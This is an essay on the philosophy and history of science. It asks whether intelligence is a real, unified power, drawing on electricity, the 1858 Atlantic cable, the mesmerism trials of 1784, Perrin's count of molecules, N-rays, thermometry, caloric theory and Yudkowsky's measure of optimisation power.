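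2. He made a tiny battery by dipping a zinc wire and a platinum wire into very dilute acid. In eight beats of his watch, or 3.2 seconds, it moved the needle as far as thirty turns of the machine had.
3. He then compared the two sources chemically, by the dark spot of iodine that each produced on treated paper. A battery current of the same strength took eight beats to match thirty turns, and twenty-eight turns were noticeably too few.

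The battery and the machine matched in both magnetic and chemical power. If these powers had been separate ingredients, the two sources could have matched in one and differed in the other. Faraday measured only these two of the five sources this way, but for them the measurement is much better evidence of a single electricity than the list of shared effects.

He concluded that the five kinds differ "not in their character, but only in degree", and that the degree depends on both quantity and intensity. A friction machine gives a little electricity at high intensity, and a battery gives a great deal at low intensity. Asking which has "more electricity" makes sense only after specifying quantity or intensity. A single property can therefore need more than one scale, and the same could be true of intelligence.

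### The Atlantic cable of 1858

Engineers ran telegraph lines over land without much theory, but long undersea cables were harder. A sharp pulse sent into one end came out late and blurred at the other, an effect engineers called retardation. An undersea cable is in effect a very long Leyden jar, with copper inside, sea water outside and insulation between them. It has to fill with charge before much current comes out at the far end.

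In 1855 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how the signal delay grows with a cable's length. The delay is proportional to the cable's resistance multiplied by its capacity to hold charge. Both are proportional to length, so the delay is proportional to the square of the length. An Atlantic cable would be about six times as long as one recently laid in the Black Sea, so its delay would be about 36 times as long. Making the whole cable six times as thick would cancel this increase, because the resistance of each mile would fall to 1/36 and its capacity would stay the same, but each mile would need 36 times as much copper and insulation.

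Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who became the electrician of the Atlantic Telegraph Company, called the law of squares "a fiction of the schools". The historian Bruce Hunt recounts the measurements that supported him in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. When Whitehouse doubled the length of a cable from 500 miles to just over 1,000, the number of pulses it could carry in a given time fell from 350 to 270. The law seemed to imply fewer than 90. He also found that sending a current through three wires at once increased the delay, and concluded that a thicker conductor would not help.

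Thomson replied that the simple law holds only for certain kinds of pulse and receiver, and that Whitehouse's results agreed with the full theory. Three separately insulated wires are also not equivalent to one thick wire, because they have much more surface to charge. But Thomson had wrongly blamed retardation for the slowness of the Black Sea cable, and he now accepted that the real cause was poor instruments. Even Faraday wrongly told a meeting of engineers in 1857 that a larger wire would be slower because it needs more charge. He overlooked the larger fall in its resistance.

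The company had already chosen a thin conductor, largely because it was short of time and money, and its specification set no electrical requirements. In 1857 Thomson found that copper wire from one supplier conducted almost twice as well as wire from another, though both seemed very pure. By then the manufacturers had made 2,500 miles of cable.

After five failed attempts, two ships completed the cable on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse planned to send signals with induction coils five feet long, which produced pulses of very high voltage, and to receive them with relays he had designed. The relays never worked as he intended, and the longest complete word the Irish station received on one was "be". The first readable words arrived there on 10 August through Thomson's mirror galvanometer, which showed very small currents by moving a spot of reflected light. Popular accounts, such as History.com's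 *First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, say Whitehouse used up to 2,000 volts. Many books repeat this figure, but Hunt notes that they give no basis for it. An engineer who tested the coils described sparks long enough to imply 10,000 volts or more.

Whitehouse used his coils steadily for only a few days, but the operators in Newfoundland used theirs for longer. The insulation already had flaws, and Hunt thinks the high voltages most likely made them worse. The directors dismissed Whitehouse on 17 August, mainly for disobeying orders. After 1 September the cable carried only isolated words, so it had worked for less than four weeks. Even so, two of its last messages saved the British government about £50,000 by cancelling an order for two regiments to sail from Canada.

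Theory also helped locate the fault. If a leak ten miles from the Irish end has the same resistance as ten miles of cable, half of a current from Newfoundland escapes through the leak and half reaches Ireland. But a current from Ireland has nearly 2,000 miles of cable beyond the leak, so only about 1/200 of it reaches Newfoundland. Whitehouse knew that weak signals in Newfoundland suggested a fault nearer Ireland, and he had men raise and repair the cable in the harbour. He doesn't seem to have realised that a fault 200 or 300 miles out could also weaken the signals badly. Thomson and a colleague measured the resistance and placed the main fault hundreds of miles out to sea, where nobody could repair it.

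Lack of theory was only one reason the cable failed. It also had kinks from a storm and from handling, and the company had rushed every stage of the work. A good theory of signalling did exist, but Whitehouse, who ran the electrical department, rejected it. The dispute shows what a theory adds to practical skill. Whitehouse measured a great deal, but without a theory he could not tell which of his results would hold for a different cable.

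### Where the comparison with intelligence holds

Yudkowsky needs an example of a power that was real before anyone could explain it, and electricity is a good one. People who touched a Leyden jar in 1746 had excellent evidence that something in it could shock them. People also used electricity before they had a theory of it, and Hacking later made the ability to use electrons central to his argument that they exist.

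However, electricity is an example chosen with hindsight. In the 1780s many people in Paris believed in "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid with which Franz Mesmer claimed to cure the sick. A royal commission that included Franklin tested it in 1784. Patients reacted to objects that they wrongly believed had been magnetised, and did not react when they were treated without knowing it. Electrical effects don't depend on belief, and neither do the achievements that Yudkowsky attributes to intelligence, such as sending a rocket to the Moon.

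People also had to discover that electricity is one thing. Gilbert could not have learned from the word "electric" that an eel and a piece of amber have something in common, and more than two centuries passed before Faraday's test. If intelligence is one thing, researchers will have to discover that too, and a list of things intelligent beings can do won't be enough. The equivalent of Faraday's measurement would be finding that two systems that match on one kind of problem also match on others. The correlation between verbal and mathematical SAT scores is much looser than the match Faraday tested, where he could notice a difference of two turns in thirty.

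Yudkowsky writes that someone who understood intelligence deeply enough could create it, and jokes that working out how to build a generator is slightly harder for intelligence than for electricity. This part of the comparison works against the essay, because the electrical generator came before the theory. Hippolyte Pixii had built one by 1832, more than thirty years before Maxwell published his equations.

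### Where the comparison fails

The total amount of electric charge never changes, so if one body gains charge, another must have lost it. Charge also has a unit, the coulomb, and people can store it in a jar or send it down a wire. Intelligence has none of these features. A teacher who makes a pupil more intelligent doesn't become less intelligent, and nobody has found a unit that lets us say a crow has a tenth as much intelligence as a person.

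Intelligence also depends on organisation. Rearranging the parts of a charged metal ball would not change its total charge if none escaped, but rearranging the cells of a brain would destroy its intelligence, even with all the same matter present. In this respect intelligence is more like a telegraph's ability to carry messages, which depends on how its parts are connected.

Intelligence may also depend on the environment, as the desert ant's way of finding its nest does, whereas a coulomb is the same amount of charge everywhere.

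These differences don't threaten the claim that intelligence is real, because a real property, such as fragility, need not be conserved or have a unit. A real property can also depend on something outside the object, as voltage does, since it is always a difference between two points. The differences matter more for whether intelligence is unified and simple. Faraday could match a battery with a friction machine because there was a definite quantity to match, and Thomson's theory of the telegraph cable relied on the fact that charge is conserved. The comparison with electricity is therefore not enough reason to expect a theory of intelligence as compact as Maxwell's.

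### Why electricity took decades to change factories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity for a different purpose. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they see AI as a "normal" technology rather than something like a separate species, though they don't think its impact will be small. Electricity fits this view because it changed a great deal but took decades to spread.

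The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of how slowly electricity was adopted. Edison and Swan introduced their electric lamps in 1879, and central power stations followed in 1881. Drawing on David's work, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, reports that in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. David (1990) estimated that electrification took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of American factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

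High electricity prices were part of the reason, and they fell substantially only after about 1914. But the factories were a bigger obstacle. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners kept this layout and used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, since it didn't pay to replace buildings and equipment that still worked. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, also found that the energy savings mattered less than the increase in output per worker and per unit of capital.

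This increase came late and suddenly. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a general cause rather than a few isolated inventions. David and Wright attribute the increase only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and firms had good reason to reorganise their work.

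Yudkowsky and his critics can therefore both appeal to electricity, because he uses it to argue that a power is real and they use it to argue that a power can take a long time to take effect. An observer in 1900 who judged electricity by factory output would have badly underestimated it. Better physics would not have sped up its adoption much, since Maxwell's equations were already 35 years old and the factories still had to be rebuilt.

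## What evidence shows that an unexplained power exists?

In the early 1780s, people thought of both electricity and animal magnetism as invisible fluids. Each could apparently make a person convulse, and nobody had a finished theory of either. Investigators could still tell that only electricity was real.

Four kinds of evidence can distinguish a real power from an imaginary one before anyone has a full theory of it. People can use the power to change something else, reach the same result about it by independent methods, measure it consistently, or predict new results from it. All four can mislead people who collect evidence carelessly.

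### Using a thing to change other things

Hacking's argument that electrons exist began with a friend's experiment. The friend was looking for free quarks, which would carry a third of an electron's charge. He suspended a small ball of superconducting niobium in a magnetic field, gradually changed its charge, and checked whether it passed from negative to positive at exactly zero. If it passed at a third of an electron's charge instead, the ball had a free quark on it. Hacking asked how he changed the charge. In a passage that Oddly Influenced (2025) quotes, the friend replies that they spray the ball with positrons to increase the charge or with electrons to decrease it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

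The experiment tested whether there were quarks on the ball. The physicists took electrons for granted and used them as equipment. In an essay from the 1980s, *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997), Hacking argues that the strongest evidence for things nobody can observe even in principle is their use as tools, "instruments not for thinking but for doing".

Spraying alone is weak evidence because it relies only on the electron's charge. Someone who believed in a continuous electric fluid could have described the same experiment as adding and removing fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, Hacking worried about this and set a stricter standard. He wrote that we should be completely convinced that electrons are real when we build new devices that use several of their well-understood causal properties to investigate something more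 doubtful. His main example was an electron gun called PEGGY II. Its builders used polarised laser light to knock electrons out of a crystal so that most of them spun the same way, then fired them at a target. Slightly more electrons scattered with one direction of spin than with the other, about one extra in 10,000. The physicists used this difference to learn something new about the weak nuclear force.

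Philosophers call Hacking's position entity realism. Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, describes it as a retreat from the truth of theories to the reality of the things they are about. On this view, a person can be sure that electrons exist while doubting every current theory of them, and the same could be true of intelligence. But Hacking's argument is more like other arguments for realism than he thought. Reiner and Pierson (1995) point out that it still depends on an inference to the best explanation. We believe in electrons because their existence best explains why the electron gun works. So manipulating a thing is very good evidence that it exists, but someone still has to rule out other explanations of the result. Being unable to manipulate a thing is not evidence against its existence, since stars exist and nobody can move one.

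### The magnetised tree and other trials of 1784

Mesmer's followers also seemed to be using their fluid. When they pointed a finger or an iron rod at a patient, the patient fell into a "crisis", with convulsions, coughing or fainting. They claimed they could store the fluid in a tree or a cup and send it through a wall.

The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism consisted of four physicians and five members of the Academy of Sciences, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Mesmer refused to deal with them, but his pupil Charles Deslon agreed to demonstrate the method. The commission's *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners* describes their trials in detail.

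Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge the fluid mainly by its cures. They refused, because many sick people recover without treatment. They mentioned a poor woman with a malignant fever who turned down all help, drank nothing but water and got well. Mesmer himself had once said that a recovery cannot prove the physician or the medicine caused it. The commissioners therefore looked for immediate effects on the body.

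The commissioners first had Deslon or a pupil magnetise them for two and a half hours once a week, and later on three days in a row. None felt anything they could attribute to the fluid. They next observed fourteen sick people, five of whom seemed to feel something. The fluid was supposed to reveal where a disease lay, but one of the five, whose right eye was badly diseased, felt pain only in his left eye, which was the better one.

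The commissioners suspected that people felt what they expected to feel. To test this, they made a lightproof blindfold from two rubber cups padded with down. Jumelin, a physician with his own version of the method, pointed his hand at a woman who could see him, and she felt heat wherever he pointed. When she wore the blindfold and he pointed at her stomach and back, she felt heat in her head and pain in her eyes and left ear. He then moved away without telling her, and the same sensations returned. After a quarter of an hour he secretly started again, and her sensations grew weaker.

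The tree trial took place in Franklin's garden at Passy:

1. Deslon chose a boy of about twelve whom he knew to be susceptible, and magnetised one apricot tree while the boy waited in the house.
2. The commissioners led the boy out in the blindfold and had him embrace four other trees for two minutes each. Deslon stood far off, pointing his cane at the magnetised tree, with commissioners between him and the boy to prevent signals.
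3. At the first tree, about 27 feet from the magnetised one, the boy sweated, coughed and complained of a slight headache.
4. At the second and third trees, 36 and 38 feet away, he felt dazed and his headache grew worse. He said he thought he was getting closer to the magnetised tree.
5. At the fourth, about 24 feet away, he fainted and his limbs stiffened.

Deslon said that all trees are naturally somewhat magnetic and that his presence had strengthened their magnetism. The commissioners answered that, in that case, any susceptible person would risk convulsions by walking in a garden. The boy had also sat opposite Deslon in the coach on the way there and felt nothing.

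This trial shows that a crisis can happen without magnetism. It doesn't show that magnetism has no effect, because the boy never reached the magnetised tree. A trial with china cups at Lavoisier's house came closer to showing that magnetism has no effect. A woman fell into a crisis at the fourth ordinary cup. When she asked for a drink, the commissioners gave her one in the cup that Deslon had magnetised. She drank it calmly and said she felt much better.

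The best evidence came from a seamstress whom the commissioners called Mademoiselle B. At Passy they sat her facing a closed door and told her that Deslon was magnetising her from the other side. He was not, but in the third minute she was trembling all over and biting her own hand. Deslon had also assured the commissioners that the fluid passes through paper. To test this, they invited her to a house, supposedly to give her some sewing, and sat her in a doorway that they had covered with paper. A commissioner behind the paper magnetised her for half an hour from a foot and a half away, while she chatted cheerfully. He then magnetised her from the same distance in full view, deliberately working in a direction that the theory said would have no effect, and within twelve minutes she had a full crisis.

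| | She believed someone was magnetising her | She did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was | Convulsions | No effect in 30 minutes |
| Nobody was | Convulsions | Her ordinary state |

Her convulsions depended on what she believed, not on what the operator did. The commissioners concluded that imagination produces convulsions even without magnetism, which produces nothing on its own. They thought pressure on the patient's abdomen and imitation of other patients also contributed to the violent scenes at Deslon's public sessions.

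The trials were small by modern standards, and most of them relied on a few highly susceptible people. The commissioners also didn't test whether the treatment helped anyone over several months. But Deslon had chosen some of the subjects himself, which makes his failure more serious. By the end he accepted that imagination played the largest part in the effects, and suggested that the new agent might simply be imagination.

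Manipulation is therefore good evidence only if the manipulator changes the supposed cause and nothing else. Deslon always changed his gestures and his patients' expectations at the same time.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

In 1900 some leading scientists still doubted that atoms existed. They agreed that atoms were useful in calculations, but no one had seen one, and earlier physicists had believed in many invisible things that did not exist. Within about ten years most doubters had changed their minds, largely because of experiments by the physicist Jean Perrin.

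*Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) begins with a glass of water that seems to be at rest. A heavy object dropped into the water sinks, but very small grains jiggle in all directions and never stop. This is called Brownian motion. If water consists of moving molecules, the grains move because molecules keep hitting them unevenly.

The theory also implies that the grains should behave like a gas. Air gets thinner with altitude because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Grains in water should thin out in the same way, but much faster, because they are much heavier. As *Perrin, Einstein, and Avogadro's Number* (2019) explains, Perrin measured how the grains were distributed by height and used this to calculate Avogadro's number, which in his day meant the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen. In one experiment with grains of resin, the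 calculation ran roughly as follows:

1. For every 100 grains near the bottom, Perrin counted 47 at a point 30 thousandths of a millimetre higher, 22.6 after another such step and 12 after a third. The number roughly halved with each step.
2. At the same temperature, oxygen would have to rise about 5.3 kilometres to become half as dense. This is about 180 million times the grains' halving distance, so a grain weighs about 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule.
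3. From the size and density of a grain, Perrin knew that its weight in water was about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. An oxygen molecule therefore weighs about 4.7 × 10⁻²³ grams.
4. Dividing 32 grams by that weight gives about 6.8 × 10²³ molecules.

A second route used the grains' sideways movement. In 1905, Albert Einstein had derived a formula for how far a grain should drift. The average squared distance is proportional to the time, and the formula includes Avogadro's number. *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* quotes his remark that if the prediction proved wrong, it would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat. The first measurements, by Victor Henri, disagreed with the formula, but the Einstein Papers Project notes that Perrin's student Chaudesaigues tested it again in 1908 and found excellent agreement.

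By 1913 Perrin had collected thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number. Besides Brownian motion, they included the blue of the sky, the charge on tiny droplets and the amount of helium that radium gives off. The results ranged from about 6 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Without molecules, there would be no reason for the colour of the sky and the decay of radium to give even roughly the same number, and the methods might have disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

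The height experiment treats visible grains and invisible molecules as obeying the same law and differing only in weight. This makes it hard for a sceptic to maintain that the constant on which the methods agree need not be a number of objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, one major sceptic after another came to accept atoms because of Einstein's and Perrin's work.

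Agreement like this is good evidence because an error in one method is unlikely to appear in the others. Biologists use the same reasoning with microscopes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives Hacking's example of small dots called dense bodies inside cells. The dots form the same pattern under ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, which work by different physical processes, so the instruments are very unlikely to be creating them.

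### N-rays and the missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The rays supposedly made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter, and observers judged the brightness by eye in a dark room. According to Tes, Blondlot soon found N-rays coming from nearly everything except green wood and certain treated metals, and dozens of other scientists successfully repeated his experiments.

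Many physicists outside France saw nothing. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* recounts how some of them met at a British scientific congress in 1904 and agreed to send one of their group to Nancy. They chose Robert W. Wood, an American optics expert who had also exposed fraudulent spiritualists.

Blondlot claimed that a prism spread N-rays into a spectrum, and he showed Wood where the lines fell. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked him to measure again. Blondlot still saw exactly the same pattern, according to the APS's *September 1904*. In another demonstration, a metal file was supposed to give off the rays. Wood replaced it with a piece of wood, and what Blondlot saw did not change, according to Kook Science's *N ray*. Wood published his account in *Nature* that month, and interest in N-rays collapsed.

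Dozens of successful repetitions had meant very little because nearly all of them used the same detector, the eye of a person who hoped to see something. Blondlot also supported his claims with photographs (MIT Libraries, 2011), which seemed to remove the human observer but had the same weakness. Wood observed that the operator moved the photographic plate by hand between exposures, so he could unconsciously expose one side slightly longer than the other.

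Perrin's methods were not completely independent either, since several of them assume that heat is molecular motion. The test is whether one mistake could produce all the results. One mistake about what the eye can judge was enough to explain N-rays, but no similar mistake would explain Perrin's thirteen results.

### How thermometers became reliable without a theory of heat

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every maker of thermometers used his own scale. Later makers agreed to mark the melting point of ice as 0 and the boiling point of water as 100, but their instruments still disagreed in between. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Lecture notes on it, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, give these readings for three thermometers in the same conditions:

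| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these can be right about the temperatures in between, but trying to find out which one is circular. We can't observe temperature directly as a number, so we infer it from something we can see, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. This requires a law that connects the height with the temperature, but to test that law we would already have to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. It arises for any quantity that we can infer only from its effects, including intelligence.

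In 1772 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without first assuming that any of them was accurate. He mixed equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 degrees on the scale he used, and calculated that the true temperature of the mixture should be 40. His mercury thermometer showed 38.6, his alcohol one 33.7 and his water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that a given amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton thought the true temperature of such a mixture was higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy thought it was lower. Each man relied on a theory of heat, and none of the theories was secure enough to settle the question.

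Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by setting a weaker requirement. He reasoned that a type of thermometer can't be reliable unless all thermometers of that type agree with each other, a test Chang calls comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass showed 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass showed 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. When Regnault filled two with air at different densities and heated them to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

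This test assumes only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. The test therefore needs no theory of heat. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove the principle, but that we could not regard something as a real quantity if it violated the principle.

Comparability can't show that an instrument is right, since clocks can all run fast by the same amount. Regnault also tried a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas, which differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees at about 320°C. Two types of instrument might each be consistent and still disagree, or no type might be consistent. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals. Mercury's failure showed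 that mercury in glass was a poor way to measure temperature, but it didn't count against temperature being real.

Regnault didn't escape the circle completely. His air thermometer had thin connecting tubes, and he used mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited, to correct for the air in them. The tubes held little air and stayed at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers nearly agree, so the imperfect instrument was good enough to help build a better one.

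Something similar happened with very hot objects. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics rejected his figures, but according to NYU's summary of Chang's argument, each of their methods was as poorly established as his. For example, a critic might time how long a hot object took to cool, which also relies on an unproven law. The critics' methods deserved some trust mainly because their results agreed with each other and not with Wedgwood's.

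A theory eventually confirmed Regnault's choice. William Thomson defined a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, he and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes. By then, people had been measuring temperature usefully for well over a century, and their measurements had helped produce the theory that later corrected them.

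### How a false theory of heat could predict well

When De Luc, Dalton and Haüy argued about mixtures, many scientists believed that heat was a substance, which Lavoisier named caloric. Its particles were supposed to repel each other, which explained why heat spreads from hot things to cold ones and why most things expand when they get warmer. Some theorists added that caloric was "sensible" when it raised the temperature and "latent" when it combined with matter without raising the temperature. This explained why ice can absorb a lot of heat while it melts without getting warmer. According to lecture notes from the LSE, squeezing a material was thought to turn latent caloric into sensible caloric.

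Pierre-Simon Laplace used this last idea to solve an old problem about sound. Newton had calculated the speed of sound as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density, and his result was about 15% too low. Laplace argued that a sound wave squeezes air too quickly for the released heat to escape. The warm air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. He multiplied Newton's figure by √γ, where γ is a number physicists could obtain from separate experiments on heating gases. For air, √γ is about 1.18, which is enough to remove the error. Physicists still use Laplace's formula.

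In 1821 he also derived the behaviour of gases from caloric. Let c be the amount of free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that the pressure of a gas is P = K₁ρ²c², because each molecule repels its neighbours, and that its temperature is T = K₂ρc², because temperature depends on how much caloric passes through empty space. K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second removes c:

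P = (K₁/K₂)ρT

So at constant pressure a gas expands in proportion to its temperature. This is correct or very nearly correct at ordinary pressures. But caloric doesn't exist. Heat is energy in transit, and temperature reflects the motion of particles.

The philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) used cases like this to make a general objection. He listed thirteen theories that were successful for a long time before scientists rejected them, including caloric, the vital force and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He said that for every successful theory we still accept, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories that failed. If so, success at prediction is poor evidence that the things a theory describes exist. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

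His ratio is hard to check because it depends on how one counts theories and how successful a theory must be to make the list. The argument also treats all evidence as equally good, although the case for atoms is far stronger than the case for the four humours was. Still, a few clear examples would be enough to show that we can't infer a theory's truth simply from its success, and caloric is one of the clearest.

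The usual reply is that the successful parts of a theory tend to survive. Augustin Fresnel assumed an ether when he derived his equations for reflected light, and the same equations appear in Maxwell's theory with a different meaning. Stathis Psillos argues that the laws behind caloric theory's successes also did not depend on heat being a substance. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Chang (2002) counters that beliefs about material caloric were central to those successes, and that a claim's survival doesn't prove it true.

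Chang and Psillos are each partly right about Laplace. Caloric led him to the correction for the speed of sound, as Chang's account would suggest. But the correction works if squeezing air quickly makes it hotter, whatever heat is, and in that sense Psillos is right that it doesn't need caloric. A false idea can lead someone to a true relation. The philosopher Kyle Stanford warns that if we use today's theory to pick out both the true parts of an old theory and the parts that made it succeed, the two sets of parts will almost certainly match.

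This dispute bears more on theories of heat than on whether heat exists. Laudan's list includes both caloric and its rival, the vibratory theory of heat, yet nobody on either side concludes that fires aren't hot. The effects and most of the measured relations between them remained under every theory. The same is true of electricity, whose "effluvial" theory is also on the list.

It is risky to rely on this reply too much, because if "heat" means whatever causes certain effects, as Kripke's and Putnam's accounts of reference suggest, the word refers to something as long as the effects have any cause. By that standard, Deslon could say that animal magnetism was real all along and had turned out to be imagination. Most people would call that a defeat, because Mesmer had claimed that something passes from the operator to the patient. A claim that a power exists must therefore include a minimum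 description that could turn out to be false. For intelligence, a reasonable minimum is that the ability belongs to the system that solves the problem, not to whoever is judging it.

### Three ways an investigation can end

Electricity is the most favorable precedent for someone who believes in an unexplained power. Its effects were real, and Faraday's comparisons of electricity from different sources pointed to one underlying quantity.

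In other cases the effects are real, but the separate agent that people thought was producing them does not exist. The standard example is vital force, which many physiologists thought enabled living things to grow, heal and reproduce. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, from a compound that did not come from an animal. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast can ferment sugar without any living cells. Supporters of vital force still had good arguments. Hans Driesch separated the cells of a two-celled sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He couldn't imagine a machine that could do this after being cut in half. Biologists now explain such results by how genes and chemical signals control cell development.

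Biologists found that being alive consists of many processes that support one another, with no extra ingredient, and no one concluded that life was an illusion. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, because viruses have some of the usual features and lack others. If intelligence is like life, people who say it is real and people who say there is no general power of intelligence could both be partly right.

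Effects can still have a unified explanation after scientists reject the agent once thought to cause them. Physicists gave up caloric and got a more unified theory of heat than they had before. In the case of animal magnetism, the convulsions were real but came from expectation, pressure and imitation, so rejecting the magnetic fluid left its believers with almost nothing they had claimed.

The worst outcome is that the effect turns out not to exist, as happened with N-rays. The sparks were not getting brighter, and all that remained to explain was why competent physicists thought they were. A similar outcome for intelligence would refute the existence claim. If intelligence instead turned out like life, the existence claim would still be true, but the unity claim would be doubtful. The power claim could also still be true, since living things have changed the whole surface of the Earth.

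### What would intelligence have to do to pass?

The manipulation test requires making a system more intelligent without giving it more knowledge, better tools or more time, then checking whether it gets better at problems that have little in common. The people marking the results should not know which version produced them, since their expectations may affect their marks. It would be better still to have the system make something whose success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a bridge that holds or a proof that a computer can check.

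To show that an unexplained power exists, independent ways of measuring it would have to rank the same systems in roughly the same order, and they would need different weaknesses. Scores on ten written examinations could all depend on fluent reading, just as results from ten laboratories could all depend on an observer who hopes to see the effect. Agreement between batteries of mental tests is therefore stronger evidence when the tests have different possible flaws. Success at tasks outside any test, or a measurement of the brain, would be a more independent check than another examination.

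At a minimum, two tests of the same type should give the same person about the same score. If two types of test were each consistent but ranked people differently, researchers would have to decide whether one was a bad instrument or whether there were two abilities. Regnault could assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, but someone measuring intelligence can't assume that a person has only one level of it without taking for granted that intelligence is a single ability.

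For prediction to be evidence of intelligence, a score from some tasks would have to forecast success at other kinds of task that nobody used in designing the score. It should also forecast better than simpler facts about the system, such as how long a person spent at school or how much text a program learned from. A good forecast would be evidence of a stable pattern in what the system can do, but it would not show which mechanism produces the pattern. The caloric theory of heat, for example, gave the right speed for sound even though caloric does not exist.

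## Can intelligence be defined without reference to human tests?

An intelligence test compares people with other people, so we can't use its scores to compare a person with a crow, a chess program or natural selection. For that, we need a definition that doesn't mention people. Several proposed definitions build on the fact that an optimiser's results are often easier to predict than its actions.

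### Predicting the result but not the moves

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he calls Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player. He can't predict Kasparov's moves. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's style from that of a lesser grandmaster, Mr G, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But if the two play each other, he still expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. That expectation could turn out to be false, so his belief that Kasparov is highly intelligent has content.

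His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict a single turn. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the city.

This is a good answer to the worry that "intelligent" might be as empty as "florbish". However, someone who knew only that Kasparov had won most of his games could make the same prediction without any idea of what he was trying to do. Calling him intelligent adds something only if it supports predictions beyond his record. For example, if we shuffled the pieces on the back row before the game, memorised openings would be useless, and someone who thought Kasparov merely had a good memory would expect him to lose much of his advantage.

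One reader objected that pinball has the same feature. Nobody can calculate a ball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied with a simplified pachinko machine, a Japanese game in which balls fall through rows of pins. If we know the chance that the ball goes left or right at each pin, we can work out where it will finish without reasoning backward from the final state. To predict the result of Kasparov's game, though, we need to know that he is trying to win.

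The reply is only partly right. If we knew the true probability of every move Kasparov would make in every position, we could also calculate that he would win, without mentioning his goals. So the two cases differ partly in what we happen to know. We learn more by changing the situation. The friend takes another road if one is closed, but the ball comes to rest against whatever blocks the hole, and it can't climb a small ridge to reach lower ground on the other side.

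Even adapting to obstacles isn't enough for intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at that temperature through cold nights and crowded parties, and we can predict the temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. Yet almost nobody would call a thermostat intelligent. A definition therefore also has to include how hard the result is to reach, or how many kinds of situation the system can handle.

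### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure how hard a result is to reach. It needs a list of possible outcomes and an ordering of them from best to worst:

1. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached.
2. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
3. Take the logarithm to base 2 and change the sign.

A system's optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Suppose a machine has to turn on ten switches. There are 1,024 ways to set them, and only one has all ten on, so reaching it takes −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If the machine leaves one switch off, eleven settings are at least as good as its result (the perfect one and the ten with a single mistake), which gives about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit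 means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the system's result.

A high figure suggests that something steered the outcome, because chance would rarely do so well. But a reader noted that if any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there was no optimiser.

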